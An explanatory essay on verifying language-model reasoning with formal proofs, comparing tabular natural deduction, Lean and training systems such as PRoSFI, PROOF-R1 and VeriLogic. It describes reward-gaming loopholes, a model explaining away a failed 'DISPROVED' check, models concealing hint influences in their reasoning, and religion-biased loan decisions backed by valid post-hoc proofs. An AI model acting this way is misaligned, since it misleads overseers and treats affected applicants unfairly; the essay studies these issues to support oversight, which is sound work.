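A solver accepts "Zoey is a knave" directly from Oliver's remark, and neither supposition appears in the proof. On puzzles with eight people, one more than in training, 80.9% of PRoSFI's solutions had both the right answer and valid reasoning, compared with 47.9% for the model trained with the answer-only reward. This is a good result for checked steps, but it doesn't show that the model can open a supposition and close it.

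So these experiments test the numbered lines, the formulas and the citations, but not the assumption column, which a format without discharge doesn't need. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do ask for proofs with temporary assumptions in ProofGrid, which is a test rather than a training method. Their checker repairs small slips so that it doesn't reject an otherwise good proof.

Adding suppositions to PRoSFI would take more than a new rule name. If the program only exempted them from the entailment test, it would accept the earlier argument about the thousand pounds. Training would then probably teach the model to make the same mistake regularly, because arguments containing it would earn the reward.

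### VeriLogic: suppositions inside Lean proofs

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proofs that can contain suppositions. The model considers in turn whether a statement is true, false or unknown. If it decides that the premises prove or refute the statement, it must supply a Lean proof.

One problem asks whether Elian has bad taste. Under the premises, he either lacks refinement or has good taste, and he can't have both good and bad taste. The Lean proof first derives from other premises that he doesn't lack refinement. It then considers the two cases. The case where he lacks refinement contradicts that result, so he has good taste. Finally, the proof supposes that he has bad taste, reaches a contradiction, and concludes that he doesn't. Lean tracks which suppositions are in force, as the assumption column does in a tabular proof.

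Each of the three parts of the response receives its own credit, which affects only the text of that part. The credit depends on whether the part's verdict is right, whether Lean accepts the proof, and whether the verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer. The "unknown" part has no proof to check, because failing to prove a statement or its negation doesn't show that neither can be proved.

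VeriLogic was released in November 2026, and its results for Qwen3-8B are averages over six sets of problems:

| Set-up | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No Lean version of the problem, no training | 80.7% |
| Lean version of the problem, no training | 90.0% |
| The same, trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| The same, trained with a reward for answers and format | 92.7% |
| The same, trained with credit for each part | 93.7% |
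| Full system, with up to three repairs after errors | 96.5% |

Giving the model the problem in Lean helped far more than any of the rewards. Giving credit for each part raised accuracy by one percentage point over the answer-only reward, which beat random rewards by less than a point. The credit still has to go to the right text, because swapping the credit for the "true" and "false" parts lowered accuracy to 72.8%.

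These figures count right answers, so they don't show how many of the answers came with an accepted proof. In a separate analysis of repairs, Lean accepted 42.3% of the proofs at first and 76.4% after the model revised them in response to error messages. VeriLogic is the closest of these systems to training a model in natural deduction, but it provides weaker evidence than PRoSFI that the training itself improves the reasoning.

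### A solver in the loop, but not in the reward

In Cao and colleagues' system, from January 2026, the model alternates between writing English and writing code for a solver or another program, and it sees the output of the code before it continues. The reward formula contains no penalty for errors in the middle of a solution, although the paper describes the method as penalising them. A right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 3. The formula also adds a bonus for good format and deducts points for too many calls to the program and for answers of the wrong length. If a solver disproved every step and the final answer was still right, the solution would earn as much as a fully verified one.

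The system's 7-billion-parameter version still averaged 51.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same data without the code and its output. Most of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, when the models had only imitated sample solutions and averaged 49.8% and 36.3%. *Sequent-Prover* also uses imitation, with 14,307 training samples that keep the reasoning, solver calls and solver replies in their original order. So a model can benefit from seeing a checker's results even without being rewarded for passing the check.

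It is unclear whether the steps became more valid. Cao and colleagues report that the share of "satisfiable" steps rose from 14.7% to 17.0% during part of the training, and they count these steps as proved. But "satisfiable" means only that the statements can all be true together. In the paper's worked example about demand curves, the proof succeeds because the solver finds the premises and the negated conclusion jointly unsatisfiable.

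### Steps that pass without explaining anything

A reward for passing steps can also encourage steps that show no reasoning. In Hattie's problem, the model could skip s1 and write only the answer, citing h1, h3 and h4. The solver would do all the reasoning, and PRoSFI would still give the full reward. PRoSFI requires each step to cite fewer than five lines, but this prevents the shortcut only in problems that need more than four premises. PROOF-R1's rule check is a better safeguard because each line has to apply a single listed rule.

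PROOF-R1 rewards steps individually, so a model might increase its reward by adding valid steps that don't help complete the proof. The program therefore gives a step at most 0.3 if its conclusion repeats an earlier one, restates a cited line, or is true whatever the symbols mean.

This leaves at least one loophole, because a model could join two unrelated premises with "and". The resulting line would be new, follow from the premises, and fit the rule, so it would score 1.0 even if the answer never used it. It would get no credit for the answer but would keep the credit for passing.

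The trained models don't seem to have exploited this. After PROOF-R1 training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 355 tokens per response, almost the same as before, while training with the answer-only reward raised the number to 836. Zhang and colleagues also compared the number of steps behind each answer with the number in a reference proof. On hard problems, the two typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and nearly 3 for the weaker 7-billion-parameter model. The weaker model's proofs were therefore often much longer or shorter than the reference proofs, even though it doesn't seem to have learned to pad them.

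### Prose that departs from the formulas

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 check the list of formulas, not the English reasoning before it. A model could write a careless explanation followed by a correct list and still get the full reward. The PRoSFI paper acknowledges that the formulas may not cover all the reasoning, so it used a separate judge.

Cao and colleagues give an example of a model's prose contradicting the result of its own check. They asked a model for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model proposed 81, which isn't a cube, and wrote a confused program to verify it. The program printed "DISPROVED". The model then wrote that the verification "initially seemed to have an error" but had confirmed 81 on closer inspection.

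The researchers blamed the requirement to verify every step, which had led the model to write solver code for sums it could have calculated directly. They made verification optional, and results in mathematics improved. This removes some pointless checks, but a model can still explain away a failed one.

VeriLogic goes further by withholding its consistency credit from any part whose verdict conflicts with the proof. But the program compares only the one-word verdict, "supported" or "unsupported", with the proof and the answer, and doesn't check the sentences in between. A safer design would show the user only the checked lines, translated into English by fixed rules, so that no separate prose could contradict them.

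### The premises arrive as formulas

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 put a formula beside every premise and answer option in the prompt. VeriLogic supplies the whole problem in Lean and excludes problems that failed Lean's checks, as well as problems with a true or false answer that had no accepted proof. The models in these experiments therefore never had to translate the question into formal language, a step that causes many of the errors in solver-based checking. PROOF-R1's guarantee that a verified proof establishes its answer depends on the formulas being faithful to the English.

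Cao and colleagues' system is the only one of the four in which the model writes its own formulas. To make the training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate existing solutions into code and predict what the code would output. Claude's predictions were all correct for 68.9% of a sample of 103 solutions. A correct prediction shows that the code did what Claude expected, but not that the code meant the same as the original English.

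Training a model to write the premises as well as the steps would reward any translation that makes the steps pass. A model that turned "if" into "only if" could earn full marks for a fallacy, as in the example of Dana's benefits, and would then be more likely to do it again. To prevent this, someone else has to settle the formulas for the premises before the model starts its proof.

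## When is a full proof assistant the better choice?

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people and language models write definitions, statements and proofs for a computer to check. VeriLogic's models used it to keep track of their suppositions, which it does much as a tabular proof does. At each point in a proof, Lean displays the statement still to prove (the goal) and the hypotheses available for proving it.

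Here is the running example in Lean:

```
example (p q : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : ¬q) : ¬p := by
  intro h3
  have h4 : q := h1 h3
  exact h2 h4
```

The first line names the premises h1 and h2 and gives the goal, ¬p, after the last colon. Lean treats ¬p as short for "p → False", where False is a statement that can't be true. So the proof assumes p and derives False.

| Lean | Hypotheses and goal afterwards | Lines in the table |
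|---|---|---|
| First line | h1, h2 ⊢ ¬p | 1, 2 |
| `intro h3` | h1, h2, h3 ⊢ False | 3 |
| `have h4 : q := h1 h3` | h1, h2, h3, h4 ⊢ False | 4 |
| `exact h2 h4` | Nothing left to prove | 5, 6 |

The middle column lists what the proof may use, so it isn't quite an assumption set, which lists only what the proof has used. When Lean derives q, the column includes the premise ¬q, although q doesn't depend on it.

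The finished proof does contain that information. Commands like `intro` just help build an expression, here essentially `fun h3 => h2 (h1 h3)`, which a small program called the kernel then checks. This relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence between natural-deduction proofs and programs, which Perrier (2025) describes in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*. The part `h1 h3` proves q and uses h1 and h3, just as line 4 of the table rests on 1 and 3. The prefix `fun h3 =>` discharges h3, so the whole expression depends only on h1 and h2.

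Lean can also list the axioms behind a whole proof. If a writer fills a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the gap appears on that list. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, uses the list to show which assumptions a certificate about a language model's output depends on. Of 46 statements the kernel checked, 17 depended on no axioms. The other 29 depended on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and some named assumptions, such as the assumption that a model had correctly judged whether a source supports a claim.

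### How the formats compare

| | Tabular proof | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | "And", "or", "not", "if", and with extra rules "all" and "some" | Also numbers, sets, functions and properties in general |
| Size of a step | One rule | One rule, or a long automatic search |
| Automation | None, unless a solver checks the steps | Extensive |
| Length | Grows quickly when numbers are involved | Often short, but some proofs run to millions of lines |
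| Readability | Requires knowing a few rules | Requires knowing the language and the names in its library |
| Code to trust | A short checker | A larger kernel |
| Demands on the model | Correct formulas, rules and line numbers | Also Lean's syntax, types and library |

The formats differ in what arithmetic they can express. In a purely propositional table, each letter stands for a whole statement, so "5 apples cost $5" and "6 apples cost $6" are unrelated letters, and every calculation has to be an assumption. With rules for "all" and for equality, a table can define addition. In the next proof, x′ is the number after x, so 2 is 0′′ and 4 is 0′′′′. UE applies a general statement to a particular number, and =E replaces a term with an equal one.

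| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | A |
| 2 | (2) | ∀x ∀y (x + y′ = (x + y)′) | A |
| 1 | (3) | 0′′ + 0 = 0′′ | UE: 1 |
| 2 | (4) | ∀y (0′′ + y′ = (0′′ + y)′) | UE: 2 |
| 2 | (5) | 0′′ + 0′ = (0′′ + 0)′ | UE: 4 |
| 2 | (6) | 0′′ + 0′′ = (0′′ + 0′)′ | UE: 4 |
| 1, 2 | (7) | 0′′ + 0′ = 0′′′ | =E: 3, 5 |
| 1, 2 | (8) | 0′′ + 0′′ = 0′′′′ | =E: 7, 6 |

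A tabular proof of 2 + 2 = 4 takes eight lines. In Lean, the proof is the single word `rfl`, which makes the kernel compute both sides and compare them.

Proving a claim about every number, such as 0 + n = n, also requires induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next, it holds for all numbers. In the table, "all" can refer to every number but not to every property, so the writer has to add a separate induction axiom for each property. Similarly, to reason about every subset of a set, the writer has to treat sets as objects and enter axioms of set theory as assumptions.

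### What a library adds

Lean users rarely start from axioms because they can cite Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved results. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Mathlib has 2.5 million lines. Citing a lemma from it works like the SI rule, which reuses an already proved sequent.

A library's definitions are at least as valuable as its lemmas, because a proof can be correct and still prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specialist spots this quickly. But stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library lacked some of the concepts, and few people will check that many lines as carefully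 as they would check two.

Proof assistants suit mathematics better than benefits rules or library fines because experts have already agreed on formal definitions for much of mathematics. A model can use those definitions instead of inventing its own symbols. Nobody maintains a comparable set of definitions for terms such as "qualifies" or "late".

### How much code must people trust?

The checker for a tabular proof is short, and the induction given earlier shows that its rules are sound. Lean's kernel handles a much richer logic, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers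 pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticises designs like Lean's for putting so much into the trusted part. He knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura still defends independent checking, because the false proof needed two different bugs to be accepted.

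The developers have since added a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Compiler bugs could still undermine this guarantee, so there is also a version in another programming language.

People worried that AI systems might search for such bugs instead of proving what they were asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he hasn't seen an AI system do this without being told to.

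### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to the hypothesis, the zeta function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed.

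*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a 17-million-line proof as correct a day after the proof was released. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Mathlib's definition is older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding zeta functions and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib.

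Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The program con-leche checked the proof's 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80.

Explaining the proof is taking longer, so mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could follow why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working draft for human readers. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, proves none of them outright, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code.

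A full proof assistant is acceptable if the goal is to establish the theorem. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that once a statement is right, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. But someone checking a model's reasoning often wants to see the steps. A Lean proof may not contain them, because one automatic command can replace a whole argument, as happened in many of the Lean proofs that passed in the PRoSFI experiment. The Lean proof may also use a different argument from the prose it accompanies, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

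### Can the model write it?

Formal proof used to take a great deal of work. Langley cites seL4, a verified operating-system core whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

Language models have changed this. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. Small models still struggle, as the Lean version of PRoSFI showed.

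So the difficulty of writing Lean is a reason to prefer a simpler format only for small models. For leading models, the better reason is that the reader may not know Lean. Three systems try to keep some of a proof assistant's rigour in a format that is easier to write or read.

### Visored: mathematical English with fixed sentence patterns

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Visored*, have the model write ordinary-looking mathematics from a fixed stock of phrases such as "Let", "Assume" and "Then". Here is one of their proofs, slightly shortened:

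- Let n be a natural number.
- The goal is to prove that the sum of 2k + 3 for k from 0 to n − 1 equals (n + 1)² − 1.
- We have that the sum equals n² + 2n.
- We have (n + 1)² − 1 = n² + 2n.
- Then the sum equals (n + 1)² − 1.

The program translates each sentence into a formal statement, and a solver with a library of rules tries to derive each claim from what came before. The program also checks that expressions make sense. For example, it accepts 1/x only if it can derive that x isn't zero. If a step fails, the model gets an error giving the exact place in the text.

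Anyone who knows some algebra can read this Visored proof, but it leaves the induction, which is the main step of the argument, to the solver. The hand-written Lean version includes the induction and cites a library lemma about sums, so it takes more background to read. Sometimes the Lean proof shows less of the reasoning. Lean proves (1/2 + 1/3)(1/2 − 1/3) = 5/36 with one command, while the Visored proof writes out the difference of two squares.

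In the test, Claude received formal statements of 244 competition problems from the miniF2F collection and proved 222 of them, including 7 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhai and colleagues set no limit on attempts and added missing rules to the solver as they went. As they make clear, the 91% success rate therefore shows how much the language can express, not how well Visored would do on new problems.

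Visored's own verdict depends on its parser and solver, which are larger than a proof checker. It can export an accepted proof for Lean's kernel to check, but the exported proofs are typically about 250 times as long as hand-written ones. Zhai and colleagues have stopped developing this version and are building a successor. They suggest using Visored to check a chatbot's answers or to reward individual steps in training, but they haven't tested either use.

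### ProofSketcher: an outline that a kernel expands

In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) ask the model for an outline instead of a finished proof. Each entry contains a goal, the facts it uses, and a method such as induction, contradiction or splitting into cases. A small kernel turns the entry into sequents. If the model splits on whether c is true, the kernel produces two sequents, one with c among the assumptions and one with ¬c. A tabular proof keeps the same record of temporary assumptions, but here the kernel writes it.

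The kernel proves simple sequents by its own rules and sends others to a solver. The solver must return a certificate, a record of its proof, which a small program checks. This goes further than VeriCoT and PRoSFI, which accept their solvers' results without such a check. When an entry fails, the model rewrites only that entry.

Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher proved 92.21% of the problems in miniF2F's test set, compared with 88.93% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. However, they don't say which language model they used or how many repairs they allowed, so we can't tell whether the outline format produced the gain. A stronger model or more attempts could explain a difference of three percentage points, so for now the design is more informative than the score.

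### Typed Chain-of-Thought: checking units and connections

Perrier's system is the least demanding of the three and covers only arithmetic word problems. GPT-5 writes a short program with premises, operations and an answer, and labels each number with a unit. For a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 loose fruit, the program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and then 120 + 67 = 187.

The checker tests whether operations fit the types of their inputs, whether units agree, and whether a chain of operations connects the premises to the answer. It would reject adding dollars to a number of berries, but it would apparently accept 6 + 20 + 67 = 93, since all three numbers are counts. A solution can also pass with some bad steps, because the relaxed standard requires only 30% of the steps to meet their rule's conditions, and the strict one 80%.

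On 199 grade-school problems, voting among solutions that met the relaxed standard gave 69.8% right answers, compared with 19.6% when GPT-5 wrote only an answer. This comparison mixes the benefit of writing steps with the benefit of checking them. Perrier's other figures help to separate the two:

| Standard | Right answers among accepted solutions | Right answers among rejected solutions |
|---|---|---|
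| Relaxed | 87.2% | 40.9% |
| Strict | 91.6% | 42.4% |

The check clearly picks out better solutions. But by these counts, 63.5% of all solutions were right before filtering, so most of the gain over 19.6% probably came from writing the steps. A separate test without filtering gave only 35.7%, and Perrier doesn't explain the difference.

### Choosing a format

For mathematics beyond simple arithmetic, Lean is the better choice if the model is strong and Mathlib already defines the concepts. A table would be longer, and its checker would provide no more certainty than Lean. If the definitions are missing, someone has to write and check them first, which may be more work than checking the proof.

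A tabular proof makes more sense for a short argument from stated rules, such as whether Sam owes a library fine. Lean could also check that argument, but any dispute would likely be about a premise, and the table shows readers who don't program which lines depend on it. The format also suits small models, and organisations that want to inspect the whole checker themselves.

If a word problem only needs a calculation, running it as a program is simpler than using either a tabular proof or a proof assistant, and unit checks like Perrier's are easy to add. Visored's approach would suit students and mathematicians who want to read the proof without learning Lean, once someone has tested it on problems its developers didn't use to build it.

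Many everyday arguments are mostly verbal but include a little arithmetic. For example, whether Charlie qualifies for benefits depends on his age, which takes one subtraction (2023 − 2005 = 18), and on a rule that someone might interpret differently. A table could set out the rule and its premises, and a solver or Lean could check the subtraction. The reader could then argue about the rule without having to read a formal proof of the arithmetic.

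## Does a valid proof show how the model reached its answer?

If a table passes the checker, its last line follows from the assumptions listed on the left. Passing does not establish that the model reached its answer by those steps, because the checker tests only the finished lines.

A loan decision shows how much a proof can differ from the process that produced the model's answer. In the table below, d means that debts take up 42% of the applicant's income, g that the applicant has always repaid on time, and a that the lender should approve the loan. The two middle columns contain separate proofs.

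| Assumption set | Line | Refusal | Approval | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | d | g | A |
| 2 | (2) | d → ¬a | g → a | A |
| 1, 2 | (3) | ¬a | a | MPP: 2, 1 |

Both proofs pass the check. Suppose d and g are both true of each of two applicants, whose applications differ only in a sentence about religion. A model that favours one religion could refuse one applicant, approve the other, and then write a proof that supports each decision. Every step would be valid, and no line would mention religion.

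In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a similar real case, though in prose. They had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university places, and changed one detail of an application at a time. Given two loan applications that differed by a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the other.

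A single pair could differ by chance, but over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some edits may have changed more than the intended detail.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

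Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those based on a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

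DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a lot. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same responses with three classifiers and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. Some classifiers checked for a mention of the hint, while others checked whether the reasoning depended on it.

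A model may also have nothing to acknowledge in some of the cases where it gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Adding a sentence to a prompt can send a long chain of reasoning in a different direction, so the model may reach the hinted answer by accident.

For tabular proofs, it matters more *where* the acknowledgement appears. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before the answer the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer.

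| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers.

The search was crude because it counted words like "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" as acknowledgement. A long thinking text can easily contain these words for other reasons, so the true share of "thinking only" cases may be lower. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, either. Even so, someone who reads only the answers will miss a great deal. This applies to tabular proofs too, since a proof that a model writes after its thinking is part of the answer.

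### Does editing a step change the answer?

If a model really works through its written steps, an error planted in one of them should affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model:

| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answers after an edit |
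|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The edits also differed, with the GSM8K edits changing numbers and operations and the others inserting false claims. But when Jia and Mu changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of the answers were wrong, so difficulty seems to matter more than the type of edit. The 40.9% may be too high, because human annotators judged that the model had ignored the edit in 40% of one group of supposed errors.

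Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy questions but contributes to the answer on hard ones. The claim about easy questions seems too strong. If somebody changes a 3 to a 7 in a model's working, the model can still get the 3 from the question. Recovering in this way shows that the model didn't depend on that one step, but not that the unedited steps did nothing. Jia and Mu also couldn't reliably tell whether a model had ignored an error or corrected it. The share of recovered traces that counted as ignoring the edit ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions.

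Larger reasoning models recover even more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tampered with the traces of nine open-weight models on problems that all nine had solved. They inserted disruptions such as random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and invented mathematical facts, then sampled eight continuations. In most settings, the models still solved nearly all the problems in a majority of the continuations. Early edits did more damage than late ones.

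Accuracy did fall when another model reworded the trace without changing its content. The reworded traces contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "wait", which von Recum and colleagues think help models recover from errors. So a trace can influence the answer through features that a tabular proof would omit even if it preserved every inference.

A cruder test removes the whole trace and measures how much the model's answer probabilities shift. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models and found that answer probabilities shifted less in the one that was more faithful by an outside criterion. A small shift is therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't using the trace.

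Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They compared it with a second language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the second model could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the second model improved together as the reasoning went on.

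The measure of this mismatch is 0 when the probe and the reader gain accuracy at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions may also have come after it had settled on an answer. But passages where a model backtracked or changed its mind appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, which suggests that they reflected real uncertainty.

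The parcel example is far easier than a GPQA question, so a capable model has probably reached the answer "the shop hasn't sent it" before it writes line 1.

### Do the citations match what influenced each step?

A line's citations could, in principle, record which earlier lines the model used when it wrote that line. *ReasoningFlow* tested something similar on free-form traces by comparing the links a reader would draw between steps with a measure of causal influence. The measured influence of step 3 on step 8, for example, is how much the probabilities of the words in step 8 change when step 3 is hidden from the model's attention.

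For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, these scores predicted the links better than chance, but little better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. They were unlikely to identify a premise cited from thirty lines back.

This could mean that the model's computation doesn't follow the argument in its text, or that the measure is poor. Hiding a step may change little if a later step repeats its content, and a nearby step may influence the wording of the next one without being a premise for it. Another language model also drew most of the links and made a fair number of mistakes. So the result doesn't show that citations misrepresent the process, but this method can't yet confirm that they represent it accurately. A proof checker doesn't need that confirmation, because it tests only whether a line follows from the lines it cites.

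### A report written after private reasoning

PROOF-R1, the training system described earlier, has the model first reason briefly in ordinary language, then write its structured steps in a separate part of the response labelled "summary". The label fits, because the model may already have chosen the answer before it writes the first checkable line.

The checker's scores and the credit for a right answer apply only to the words of the structured steps, not to the free-form analysis. A separate penalty discourages the whole response from drifting too far from the original model's style. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that a verified proof establishes its answer would still hold if the model had picked the answer at random and then looked for a proof.

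In Chen and colleagues' PRoSFI, too, the model can use everything in its prose when it writes the steps, but it doesn't have to include any particular consideration from the prose in those steps.

Sometimes the model's analysis and its structured steps clearly share their reasoning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an untrained model derived a fact that would have settled the question, then treated it as open and answered "uncertain". It made this mistake in both parts. A few examples like this can't establish how often the parts agree, and nobody seems to have run the hint test on PROOF-R1 or PRoSFI.

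Making the model think in numbered lines probably wouldn't solve this, since the probe results suggest that the answer to an easy question may be settled before the model writes the first line. It seems better to keep the private reasoning for anyone who needs to investigate. One advantage of rewarding only the table is that the model gets no direct reward for making its private reasoning look respectable.

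Training a model to produce "faithful" steps doesn't necessarily make its proofs show how it reached its answers. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *FaithRL* a 31.1% improvement in the proportion of faithful steps on tasks like those used in training. They count a step as faithful if the evidence needed to answer the question supports it. The refusal proof could pass such a test if the lender's documents contained line 2, regardless of what made the model refuse.

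### What can an overseer learn from the assumption column?

Checking the proof rules out one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model takes a clearly illogical shortcut to its answer without disclosing it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models doing this on prompts with no planted hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 that people had confirmed as faulty, but also in 40 of the other 56, so this is only modest evidence that the model could tell good steps from bad. A proof checker would reject the shortcut, so the model would need a valid argument for its answer, but it could still look for one after choosing the answer.

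The left-hand column shows the premises an argument depends on. The refusal depends on lines 1 and 2, so an overseer can ask whether debts of 42% should rule out a loan. If the lender has no such rule, the refusal is unjustified, and the overseer can overturn it without knowing the model's motive.

The column also lets the lender compare decisions. Suppose the lender requires every conditional to be a general rule for all applicants. The refusal then depends on the rule "nobody with debts of 42% should get a loan", and the approval depends on "everyone who has always repaid on time should get one". Since both applicants have debts of 42% and a perfect record, the two rules can't both be right. A program could collect the assumptions from thousands of decisions and use a solver to look for such conflicts, even if nobody suspected that religion was involved. No one appears to have tried this.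 A model could evade the check by writing rules so narrow that each fits only one applicant, but a person could spot those fairly easily.

The column can't show a consideration that the model never wrote down. Religion has no line in either proof, so it has no number. The column also can't show relevant facts that the model left out. A model that recommends a supplier can list four true statements in that supplier's favour and omit that a competitor is cheaper. If it also assumes that those four statements are enough to justify the choice, the proof is valid. An overseer can question that assumption, but has to learn about the competitor's price from another source.

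To find influences that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, someone has to change one detail of the input and run the model again, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This works whether or not the model discloses them, but the experimenter has to think of the right detail to change. In one trial, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased and to hide the bias, and their method found 34 of the 40 planted biases.

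### When is the certificate enough?

One reply is that a proof is useful wherever it came from. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they prove it, and some have had bad motives for wanting it to be true. A valid proof from true premises still has a true conclusion, whatever the motive behind it.

When other people can supply and confirm the premises of a valid proof, an overseer who has approved those premises can act on the answer without asking why the model gave it. A theorem is the clearest case. The same applies to whether Charlie qualifies for benefits, if the agency has fixed the wording of the rule and checked his age and address, and to Sam's library fine, once somebody has settled what counts as late.

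A valid proof doesn't show how the model reached its answer when the model supplies the deciding judgement, such as "debts of 42% are too high" or "this candidate's experience outweighs her lack of a degree". Reasonable people could accept premises that lead either way, so a capable model can write a valid proof for either answer. The applicant is entitled to ask why the model gave one answer rather than the other, and the proof doesn't explain that. A lender can avoid this problem by writing the rules before the model sees any applications, but it then gives up discretion in unusual cases.

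A valid proof about one applicant is also not enough to decide how far to trust the model in future, because it doesn't show how the model would treat the next applicant or whether it behaves differently when nobody checks its premises. A lender who wants the model to handle applications unsupervised needs to test it on pairs of applications that differ in one detail, and to read its private reasoning when the two decisions don't match.
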